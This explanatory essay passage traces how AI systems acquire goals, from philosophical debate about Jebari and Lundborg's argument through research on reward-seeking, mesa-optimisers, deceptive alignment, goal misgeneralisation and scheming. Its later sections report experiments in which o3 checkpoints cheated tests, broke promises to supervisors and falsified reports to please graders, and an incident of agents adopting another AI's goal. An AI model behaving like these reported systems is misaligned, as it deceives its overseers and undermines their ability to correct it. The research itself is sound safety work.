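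The argument starts from Hume's view that action needs both beliefs and desires. On this view, improving beliefs doesn't supply desires, just as improving a map doesn't give a traveller a destination.

Philosophers explain the difference by "direction of fit". Someone who believes that it is raining under a clear sky is mistaken and ought to change the belief to fit the weather. Wishing for rain under the same sky is not a mistake, and the wish comes true only if the weather changes to fit it. Beliefs therefore have a mind-to-world direction of fit, and desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit.

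Jebari and Lundborg conclude from this that a wish can gain support only from other wishes. A person can check a belief about rain by looking out of the window, but nothing they see there can confirm a wish for rain. A farmer who wants a good harvest, however, may come to want rain as well.

They then call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many kinds of situation. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad, and in another place it would produce a different desire. Pain is also productive, because an animal that has hurt itself learns to avoid many similar dangers. By contrast, a program that loses points for losing at chess would need a new scoring rule before it could learn Tetris.

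AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, plays chess better than any human, but Jebari and Lundborg consider its desire unproductive. It wants to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. That desire can produce an even narrower one, such as moving a pawn from d2 to d3. AlphaZero doesn't have the broader desire to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

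Iron Ore AI, an imaginary machine used as a contrast to AlphaZero, wants to produce pig iron from iron ore. At first it knows very little, and its makers take it for a specialised tool. It then learns that it could make more iron if it were more intelligent, and improves itself. Later it learns that there is a lot of ore under people's homes, that removing the homes is the best way to reach it, and that the residents will object, so it starts planning how to stop them from interfering. All this comes from the desire it had on its first day. On this account, AlphaZero could never come to make such plans by getting better at chess.

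The argument has four steps:

1. The world can correct an agent's beliefs but not its desires.
2. So an agent gets new desires only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A narrow desire can't produce a broader one.
4. So a specialised machine can't become a general agent by itself.

Jebari and Lundborg use "by itself" to mean that the machine does this through self-improvement. They accept that people could build a general agent on purpose. They think researchers are unlikely to build an Iron Ore AI while believing it to be specialised, and they set that possibility aside without trying to rule it out.

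### Problems with the steps

The first step is true in one sense, since a drought doesn't show that a wish for rain was mistaken. But direction of fit is about what would satisfy a desire, while the second step is about what can cause one. A blow to the head can cause a belief without being evidence for it, and an event can likewise give an agent a new desire without showing that the desire is correct. So the second step holds only because it allows for outside influences, and it places no limit on what those may be.

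Jebari and Lundborg sometimes omit outside influences and write as if desires could come only from earlier desires. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* points out that this leads to a regress, because no machine could then acquire its first desire. The reply distinguishes two ways in which desires arise. An agent can work out that something new would help it get what it already wants, or some process can modify the agent. For example, a program that learns the video game StarCraft starts with random settings and no desire to win. The training procedure adjusts the settings after each round of play, and the program eventually tries to win without having reasoned its way to that aim from an earlier one.

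The third step looks open to counterexamples. A chess player who wants only to win one tournament may come to want money for the journey, good health and a quiet place to sleep, and each of these desires will guide her behaviour outside chess. Jebari and Lundborg could answer that her original desire must have been productive all along, since it could produce the others. That reply would make the third step true almost by definition, but it would also mean that nobody can tell how productive a desire is without knowing what it would produce in an agent that knew more.

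AlphaZero knows only about board positions and can only make moves. Jebari and Lundborg define a desire as a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about. By that definition, a program with AlphaZero's desire that also knew about opponents and electricity might take an interest in both. Jebari and Lundborg would reply that the desire itself is confined to the board. That may be so, but AlphaZero would behave the same way if its desire were broad and only its knowledge and available actions were narrow.

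Their other examples raise the same difficulty. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a game in which a computer earns points when its character saves sheep, and a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark suggests that the computer will learn to keep its character alive, since a dead character saves no sheep. Jebari and Lundborg think it learns only which sequence of left, right, up and down moves scores well, so it wouldn't avoid some other predator in the same maze. A programmer could test this, and the result would probably depend on the training. A program trained in one maze with one wolf might well memorise a route, while one trained with hundreds of different predators in hundreds of mazes might avoid a new predator.

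They give a similar answer about machines that work in the real world. Someone had suggested to them that a robotic lawnmower might learn that sticks jam it, and so come to want to remove the tree that drops them. They reply that household robots follow much narrower rules, such as turning at some angle after bumping into an object. That is a fair description of a simple robot vacuum cleaner, but not of systems that learn their behaviour from a wide range of tasks.

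In the sharpest version of this complaint, a commenter on the reply wrote that the argument overlooks systems that learn by imitating people, and that a language model that has to predict text written by agents might learn to act like an agent. If it did, Jebari and Lundborg could call it an Iron Ore AI and say that it had been a general agent from the start. But then the only way to find out which machines are Iron Ore AIs would be to run them.

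Jebari and Lundborg call AlphaZero "superintelligent" because it achieves its own goal better than any human could. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg* also disputes this use of the word, noting that Legg and Hutter's definition requires success at goals in general. If success at one's own goal were enough, a rock whose goal was to do nothing would be superintelligent, because people have to eat and so could not achieve that goal as well.

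### Goals that nobody chose

The most serious objection is that training is an outside influence. A machine can therefore acquire broad desires during training without contradicting any of the argument's four steps, even if nobody chose them.

Whether this counts as a machine changing "by itself" depends on what is considered part of the machine. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg* compares two descriptions of the same training run. In the first, the agent is the policy, and a separate training procedure adjusts it. In the second, the agent includes both, so it adjusts itself. Either way, the agent starts without general agency and may develop it if its training is complex enough. Jebari and Lundborg could say that a policy combined with a training procedure is already a general agent, because the procedure can adapt the policy to so many circumstances. But by that standard, Bostrom wouldn't have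 been describing a specialised machine either, because his scenario involves evolutionary search, which is a training procedure of the same sort. The reply considers it too much of a stretch to call either training procedures or evolutionary search general agents, since they are simple, blind processes that can produce general agents.

Jebari and Lundborg come close to conceding the point when they discuss animals. Rabbits and people have broad desires that their distant ancestors lacked, so something must have produced broader desires from narrower ones. Jebari and Lundborg answer that natural selection did it from outside, and call selection pressure "a kind of 'programmer'". But natural selection, unlike a programmer, has nothing in mind, and nobody decided that rabbits should get hungry. So even if a machine didn't generate its own desires, it doesn't follow that anyone designed them.

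The three things that the warehouse robot might have learned to steer towards illustrate the difference.

| Learned goal | Did it come from outside, through training? | Did the makers' scoring rule reward it directly? | Did the makers intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered parcels | Yes | No, the rule counts scans | Yes |
| Scans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parcels under green lamps | Yes | No | No |

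In every case the robot has only what its training gave it. But its makers intended only one of the three goals, and they wrote down a different one.

Jebari and Lundborg regard their argument as good news because, if general agency has to come from outside, people can monitor and limit its creation. They add that evolution inside a computer is slow and inefficient unless researchers guide it. Monitoring is easier if someone has to start the process, but people who start a training run without knowing what it will produce are in a much weaker position than people who write a desire into a program.

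### Reward as the source of the final goal

Dung makes the related claim that in reinforcement learning, the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal. He deliberately uses a thin notion of a goal, on which attributing a goal to a system only describes a pattern in its behaviour. He thinks the same notion could apply to a future superintelligence.

If that is right, the final goals of many AI systems come from a process that doesn't depend on their intelligence or reasoning. Dung suggests that this may be one way AI systems differ from people, but he allows for exceptions. In Russell's alternative, the reward function isn't fixed from outside, and the machine has to learn what people want. And some philosophers deny that a system that only learns from labelled examples can have goals at all.

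The claim is plausible for a system that stays in conditions like those of its training. But a pattern of behaviour includes what the system would do in other conditions, which the reward function may not determine. The scan-seeking robot and the lamp-seeking robot earn the same rewards in the training hall but go to different bays outside it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, observes that trained systems often don't adopt the reward as their goal, especially when they are used in conditions that differ from training.

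Even if Dung is right, machines may not want what their designers want. He cites game-playing programs that went round in circles for points. Their designers wrote the scoring rule but hoped the programs would play the game.

### A drive that training cannot change

One response is to fix a machine's basic drives so that learning can't change them. LeCun (2022), then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed such a design. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes its "cost module", which produces a single number that measures the agent's discomfort. Part of the number comes from an intrinsic cost, which engineers hard-wire and training never alters. It covers such things as damage to the agent and breaches of built-in rules of behaviour. The rest comes from a critic, which learns to predict the future intrinsic cost.

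The agent also has a world model, which predicts the state of the world after each action. To plan, it imagines different sequences of actions, and for each one adds up the cost of the states $s_0$ to $s_T$ that it expects to pass through:

$$C(s_0) + C(s_1) + \dots + C(s_T)$$

The machine chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest total expected cost. Suppose a delivery robot is low on battery. If it keeps working, it expects costs of 0, 0 and then 10, when it runs out of power in a corridor. If it goes to the charger, it expects a cost of 2 for the detour and 0 after that. So it goes to the charger, although no engineer told it to at that moment. The learned part of the cost module can set subgoals like this one, while the intrinsic cost stays the same.

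Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes LeCun's position paper as describing machines whose behaviour is "driven by intrinsic objectives" rather than by external rewards. "Intrinsic" here means that the machine computes its cost function internally, but engineers still decide what that function is. A machine's drive can therefore be internal and permanent even when someone else chose it entirely.

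This is a plan for a machine that wants only what its designers gave it, so it doesn't show that all machines are like that. If no machine could acquire other drives, there would be much less reason to protect the designers' chosen drives from training.

The plan also depends on what the engineers write. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design might lead to controllable and kind machines only if someone solves a hard problem about the intrinsic cost. If the intrinsic cost module treated human pain as a cost, for example, it would need a reliable way to recognise pain, and a sufficiently capable planner could keep pain low by means that everyone would hate, such as keeping people unconscious.

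The goal may change even if the module is kept fixed. If the module works from the world model's summary of a scene, and further learning changes what the parts of that summary represent, the same rule will start scoring something different. Engineers could avoid this by having the module read raw signals from cameras and microphones, but it is very hard to define pain or kindness in terms of pixels.

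LeCun has kept to the general approach. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he later predicted future systems would be driven by objectives and made safe by construction through built-in guardrails, much as careful engineering keeps aeroplanes safe. Brown University (2026) reports that he still wants machines to plan with world models and regards language models as essentially a dead end. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion.

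### What developers supply now

The leading AI companies have continued to build on language models, whose aims have many sources. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) list the initial training on text, reinforcement learning, training to follow instructions, system prompts (standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything), users' prompts and accumulated memories. They write that no human fully controls or observes this mixture. Levine adds that developers now use "character training" to shape a model's personality and values.

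Developers need some account of the character and values they are aiming for, and several have published one. Anthropic describes what it wants for its Claude models in a constitution. OpenAI reorganised its own document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases it on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the new version, models should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what those people value, within limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

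Such a document is deliberately less specific than a list of commands. A command to deliver forty parcels to bay 3 settles what a robot should do while the bay is open, but a robot asked to be faithful to people's intentions has to work out what they intend when it finds the bay on fire. If training has succeeded, the developers have given the machine a general aim, but it has to form the particular aims itself.

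Users supply particular aims too, and Turing foresaw the need for this. Teaching by reward and punishment alone is slow and, for a child, painful. He imagined a pupil who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. So he wanted a second, "unemotional" channel for giving the machine orders in some language. In his example, the machine records that its teacher has told it to do its homework and that everything its teacher says is true. From these it derives the instruction to do its homework, and it starts because of the way its makers built it.

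In Jebari and Lundborg's terms, a disposition to carry out instructions is about as productive as a desire can be. Combined with a belief about what the user wants, it can produce a desire to book a flight, fix a program or win at chess. They thought a machine like Iron Ore AI would probably exist only if someone wanted to create a general agent. Many companies now want to create one. So even if Jebari and Lundborg are right about AlphaZero, their argument gives little reassurance about the agents that companies have built since.

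Someone could still defend the claim that a machine wants only what its makers gave it by arguing that they gave it one final goal, to follow instructions, and that everything users ask for is a means to that goal. This defence works only if training did produce that goal. Arbel and colleagues note that AI agents pursue a task as they understand it and develop subgoals along the way, so even an obedient agent may do things that neither its makers nor its user had in mind.

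The instructions needn't come from a person, either. Levine reports that in a hacking incident in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that another AI agent, not a human, had supplied. Turing's pupil would have the same weakness unless it could tell its teacher's messages from everyone else's.

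## How training turns an objective into a learned goal

Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little about what went on inside it. Developers today write the training procedure and can inspect every number in the finished network, yet they often can't tell what goal it has learned. One reason is that training usually scores only behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour.

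### How a reward changes a network

At any point in training, a network gives each available action some probability. The training program lets the network act, scores the result, and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the adjustment after an action $a$ in a situation $s$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

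$\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network assigns to the action $a$ in state $s$. The term with $\nabla$ is the direction to shift the weights to make that action more likely. $A$ is how much better the result was than average, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose the warehouse robot makes ten runs and earns 1 point on each of the six where it gets a parcel scanned. Its average score is 0.6 points per run. Each successful run scored 0.4 above average, so the program makes the robot's moves on that run more likely. Each failed run scored 0.6 below average, so the program makes the moves on that run less likely.

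After a successful scan, the program strengthens whatever in the network produced the robot's moves, whether or not those moves helped. If the robot circled a pillar on its way to the scan, that run strengthens circling too. Over thousands of runs such accidents mostly cancel out, because the robot also circles pillars before failures. But if a green lamp hangs above every scanner, the robot heads for the lamp before every success, so the effect of heading for the lamp doesn't cancel out.

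The reward determines how far and in which direction the program moves the weights. The formula does not require the robot to detect the reward, and the robot may have no sensor that could.

A behaviour also has to occur before the program can score it, which gives common behaviours an advantage. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for language models that learn from tasks with checkable answers. In simplified form it is

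$$\Delta \pi(\tau) = \eta\, \pi(\tau)\, f(\tau) + \text{noise}$$

where $\tau$ is a complete attempt at a task, $\pi(\tau)$ is its present probability, and $f(\tau)$ is how strongly training currently favours it. Biologists use a similar equation to describe how variants spread through a population. Suppose training favours two methods equally, with $\eta f = 0.1$, but the model uses one method 40% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. The first gains 4 percentage points and the second gains a hundredth of a point. After many rounds the first may have crowded out the second, although neither was better.

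In *Puria's Shortform* (2026), an AI safety researcher who posts as Puria applies the same idea to motives. When a behaviour earns a high reward, training makes the model more skilful at it and also strengthens the motive behind it, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on in that situation.

### Turner's argument about reward

People who worked on AI safety used to say casually that a reinforcement learner wants reward, and many feared that a clever one would take control of its own reward signal. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that wanting reward doesn't follow from how training works. In his metaphor, reward "chisels" habits of thought into a network, and he argued that a network shaped this way need not want reward.

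Turner imagined a robot that earns reward for picking up rubbish. Training might strengthen a pattern inside it such as "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, grab it". The robot would then collect rubbish without any concept of reward. It also wouldn't automatically want to tamper with its reward counter. If it never tampered during training, reward never strengthened tampering, so it would need some other reason to start.

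On this argument, training need not make a network aim at reward. A network might learn to do so, but only if it has some concept of reward and training strengthens the patterns that use it. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related distinction in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). A system is reward-hacking if it does something that scores well but that its designers didn't intend. It is reward-seeking if it works out what would score well and acts on that. One of Meinke's examples is a boat in a racing game that goes round in circles for points, much like the game-playing programs that Dung cites.

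| | Considers what will earn reward | Doesn't consider what will earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Does something unintended that scores well** | A model writes code that only passes the tests, having concluded that this will score higher | The boat goes round in circles |
| **Does what the designers intended** | A model avoids that trick because a grader would probably notice | A model simply solves the coding task |

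The scoring rule explains how the boat learned to circle, but points weren't the boat's goal, because it had no representation of them. This is a problem for Dung's claim that the reward function determines a system's final goal. The model that avoids the trick is harder to detect, because anyone who reviewed only its code would approve of it.

### Networks that search for plans

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens if a network learns to be an optimiser. Training searches through possible settings of the weights for a network that scores well. On a hard task, it may find a network that also searches, by considering several plans and choosing the best. Filan had worried about this kind of hidden optimiser when he wrote about bottle caps.

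Such a network needs a standard for ranking its plans. Training selects this standard based on the behaviour it produces, so the network may do well on every training task with a standard that differs from the reward function. Hubinger and colleagues called the network a mesa-optimiser and its standard a mesa-objective. They concluded that writing an objective that matches the developers' intention is a separate problem from making sure that the network's standard matches that objective.

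They were most concerned about deceptive alignment. A network with a different objective might understand that it was in training and behave perfectly for the time being, because misbehaviour would lead its developers to change it.

Hubinger and colleagues pictured a network with one objective and an explicit search, whereas Turner pictured a collection of habits that different situations trigger. These are different predictions about what developers will find, but both imply that a correct reward function doesn't guarantee the intended goal. This was still mostly theoretical when Hubinger and colleagues wrote.

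### The coin and the end of the level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced the first clear experimental case in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. The agent earned a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

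This is goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its skills in the new situation but used them to go to the wrong place. If it had fallen into the first pit, that would have shown only a lack of skill. The reward function was not at fault, since it rewarded only getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the far right" had earned the same score on every training level.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes CoinRun as a famous case of a system that does the right thing for the wrong reason. Another is a program for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays that learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

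### What agents carry over from earlier training

In CoinRun, the agent had one goal and one round of training. Developers usually train modern systems in several stages with different objectives, so it matters whether a new objective replaces the old one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests this with small networks that steer through mazes.

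Each maze was an 8 by 8 grid containing a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent saw the maze as an image and could move up, down, left or right. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other move. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black goal, which produced 96 more agents and 108 in all.

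For the test, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 rounds with each pair. These agents had never had to choose between two objects, and their training hadn't rewarded any particular choice.

The agents might have wandered about at random. Instead, most of their choices fitted a consistent ranking. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

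$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when they differ by 1. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, correctly naming the more popular object about 90% of the time. These agents had preferences, defined as dispositions to choose, over objects that no designer had ranked for them.

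The agents valued shape more than colour. They also kept valuing the features of their first goal after the second stage of training, even when that stage no longer rewarded those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young treat an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, and training as raising the goal object's value to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and the agent learns the value of shapes three times as fast as the value of colours. An agent that starts from zero and trains on red crosses ends up valuing crosses at 3 and red at 1. It then trains on red rings. Red already contributes 1 of the 4 points, so the agent adds only 3 more, 2.25 for rings and 0.75 for red, which brings red to 1.75. A red ring is now worth 2.25 + 1.75 = 4, but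 a red cross is worth 3 + 1.75 = 4.75, so the agent would still choose red crosses about twice as often as red rings.

The full version also allows training on one feature to affect others. It uses a single set of 57 settings to describe 298 agents, each with 4.8 million weights. Brown and Young trained some of these agents with a distracting second object in the maze. When they fitted the full version only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

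The study used one type of network and one type of task, and it trained each agent only once. The strong effect of shape probably reflects how that type of network processes images, so it wouldn't necessarily appear in a language model. The study does show that retraining can add a goal without removing the previous one. If the warehouse company retrained its lamp-seeking robot in a hall without lamps, the robot might do well there and still head for the first green lamp it saw outside.

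### Rewards that mix means with ends

In CoinRun and the mazes, the reward function expressed exactly what the designers wanted, but a reward function that developers fit to people's choices may already contain a mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly assumes she prefers the taste, it will keep cooking vegetables even when it could find her a healthier ice cream.

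In their model, $r$ is how good a situation is in itself and $V$ is its value, which also takes into account what it is likely to lead to. A learned reward $\hat r$ mixes the two if, apart from its scale and starting point,

$$\hat r = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta\, V$$

where $\beta$ is the degree of mixing. At 0 the learned reward is correct, and at 1 it treats means entirely as ends.

Marklund and colleagues then describe an agent that moves between three situations. It spends most of its time in an ordinary situation worth 0 points. Occasionally it gets the chance to move to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. The stepping stone leads to a prize, after which the agent returns to the ordinary situation and has to wait for another chance.

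Suppose the prize is worth 100 points and the average wait is 98 steps. A full round then takes 100 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose people's choices make the stepping stone look attractive because of where it leads, so the learned reward gives it 5 points instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full round earns 105 points, or 1.05 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and loses a point on every step by the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

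Marklund and colleagues proved that even slight mixing has this effect in their example if the prize is large enough and hard enough to reach again. They also showed that mixing can arise when people choose partly by what they expect to happen later, but the learning method assumes that they judge only the immediate result. If people compare single steps from the same starting point, the method learns $V$ instead of $r$ with enough data, so $\beta$ is 1. Comparisons of longer stretches of behaviour produce a mixture.

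They expect similar trouble in realistic settings where the things people ultimately want are rare and the means to them are easy to repeat, but they haven't proved this in general. The agent in the example does exactly what its specified objective rewards. Its designers gave it its final goal, though they never held that goal as a final one themselves.

### Three kinds of motive that training can favour

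The examples so far each involve one possible mistake, but the behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, compares motives in general. It starts from the idea that a trained system will tend to contain the patterns whose effects on behaviour helped them survive training. A motive is any pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a certain result. The model uses motives to predict behaviour and doesn't assume that the system feels anything.

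A coding agent, for example, might be rewarded for the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. To predict whether a motive will spread, a researcher asks what an agent with that motive would do, how much reward it would earn, and how much influence the motive would gain from that reward. Three kinds of motive could gain the maximum influence.

Some agents would seek reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as keeping their influence over the system's behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls all of these agents fitness-seekers and describes reward-seeking as a natural possibility because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about means. Fitness-seekers can behave differently from one another. If developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, a reward-seeker will accept, but an agent that wants to keep its influence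 will refuse because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it.

Other agents would be schemers. A schemer wants something that its influence could later bring about, such as a great many paperclips, and earns reward in order to stay in a position to get it. Almost any long-term goal could have this effect, so good results in training would reveal very little about which goal a schemer had. (Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that one model, GLM-5.3, sometimes considered how its actions in training would shape later behaviour.)

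The remaining possibility is a mixture of local drives with no overall aim. An agent might care about passing tests when it writes code and about sounding agreeable when it chats. Each drive has to work only in the situations that trigger it. The agent's behaviour in other situations depends heavily on which drives it has.

The goal the developers intended can score lower than all three if the reward is flawed. Suppose 5 out of 100 coding tasks have faulty tests. An agent whose goal is to write correct code passes 95, while one whose goal is to pass the tests, including the faulty ones, passes 100. Training therefore pushes towards the second agent, although the difference may be too small to matter if training stops early.

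Several motives could earn the top score, so the score alone doesn't determine which one training produces. Scheming takes extra reasoning, which may count against it. On the other hand, there are far more possible schemers than reward-seekers, because many different long-term goals could motivate scheming. Critics reply that counting possibilities proves nothing unless the count reflects how networks learn. That seems right, since programmers write working programs even though there are far more ways to write one that crashes.

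The tests developers run before releasing a system also select among motives. They should catch many reward-seekers but are less likely to catch a competent schemer, because it would be trying to pass.

The model works poorly when the order of events matters. For example, an agent that loses points early in training for a crude way of cheating may never try a subtler one that would have earned points. The model may also fail for advanced systems that reflect on their own motives and revise them.

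### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's output, rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader.

Telling the model the grader's preferences in its instructions would have been unreliable, since a capable model may disbelieve a strange claim or recognise a test. In one case a model chose what users wanted, and its stated reason was that graders would reward this. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents left out how AI models responded to those preferences, so that the model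 would have no behaviour to copy.

They began with matters of programming style that have no correct answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. At first they taught a model the preference of one party at a time, but this was misleading. A model that learned that the grader liked double quotes might conclude that users liked them too, and use them for the users' sake. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader wanted double quotes and users wanted single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

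$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants double}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader wants single})$$

where each rate is how often that copy uses double quotes. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed users would have a negative gap.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. According to their accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a second model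 that had picked up cheating less thoroughly showed a much smaller change.

They then applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. These checkpoints came from a training run meant only to improve ability, with no safety training, so they differ from the released o3. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users, leadership and an invented European law.

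Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
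|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before training on the documents, the late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate, and the large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In that version the leadership wanted the task finished, so by being honest the checkpoint went against its developers' supposed wishes. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because the documents mentioned honesty so often. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, also showed a small gap between the two sets of documents at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

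Some checkpoints also reasoned openly about graders. When a user asked one checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, the checkpoint answered 4. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, so Højmark and colleagues compared behaviour instead of relying on what the models wrote.

The researchers can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. They also treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one kind of task and not in another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a programmer who posts as vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after this type of training. The effect didn't appear. One repetition isn't enough to tell whether the model, its training or some detail of the method caused the different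 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that every model behaves like o3.

These results support Turner in part. The early o3 checkpoint had already had some training with rewards, yet the grader's preferences only modestly affected whether it kept its promise. In Olmo 3, more such training apparently made no difference. So a system doesn't come to seek reward simply because rewards shaped it. But the results count against reading Turner as saying that reward would never become an aim. The late checkpoint, unlike the circling boat, had a concept of a grader, and it often acted on that concept against other people's wishes. Turner's account of the mechanism can accommodate this, because training can strengthen "find out what the grader wants and do it" just as it strengthens "grab the rubbish".

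The experiment doesn't show whether reward was a final goal for the late checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes a schemer that pleases its grader for some further purpose, and their test would give the same result for that schemer as for a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

### Which traits spread

If o3 became more reward-seeking as its training went on and Olmo 3 didn't, a difference in their training may explain why. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that the variety of training tasks matters. Suppose a program has 1,000 training attempts to share among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced about 100 times. With 100 kinds of task, that falls to about 10. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can help on every task, so it can be reinforced up to 1,000 times in either case.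 In this model, reward-seeking can outgrow the narrower tricks even if it is very rare at the start, provided the tasks are varied enough.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research put such arguments into a more general form. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

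If designers move the coin around when training an agent on CoinRun, always running right no longer earns full reward, and the agent has to learn something closer to the intended goal. But varying the tasks may not prevent reward-seeking in a model that understands graders, because a reward-seeker can still do well on each task, and the variety may even help it. The prediction is that variety favours general strategies, including useful ones such as arithmetic and careful checking.

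### What human text brings in

The robot and the maze agents began with random weights, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning after it has been pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of human writing. The only objective specified in pretraining is accurate prediction. But representing anger and what angry people try to achieve helps the model predict how an angry customer's letter will continue. The same applies to loyalty, ambition and the wish to be liked.

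*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a model's motives as high-level features that it uses to simulate characters. These features influence which words the model produces, but the article doesn't claim that the model feels the corresponding desires. On this account, a language model contains the materials for many human-like motives before anyone trains it with rewards. The developers chose the training text, or at least the method of collecting it, but they didn't specify the motives and couldn't have listed them.

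Later training selects among the tendencies a model already has. Geodesic, a research group that studies what models bring into reinforcement learning, points to a rich-get-richer effect, in which tendencies that start out strong get most of the reinforcement. Suppose a pretrained model cheats on one attempt in 10,000, and makes 2,000 attempts on which cheating would be rewarded. The probability that it never cheats is $0.9999^{2000}$, or about 82%. If text about honest programmers has made cheating that rare, the flawed reward will probably never reinforce it.

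Mallen and Shlegeris's model treats the tendencies an AI system starts with as something like prior odds, which training then shifts. Many current AI models probably finish training without ever trying some forms of cheating that would have raised their score, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. The influence of text is likely to shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning. Even then, the motives it strengthens will often come from pretraining, because a reward can strengthen only what the AI already does at least occasionally.

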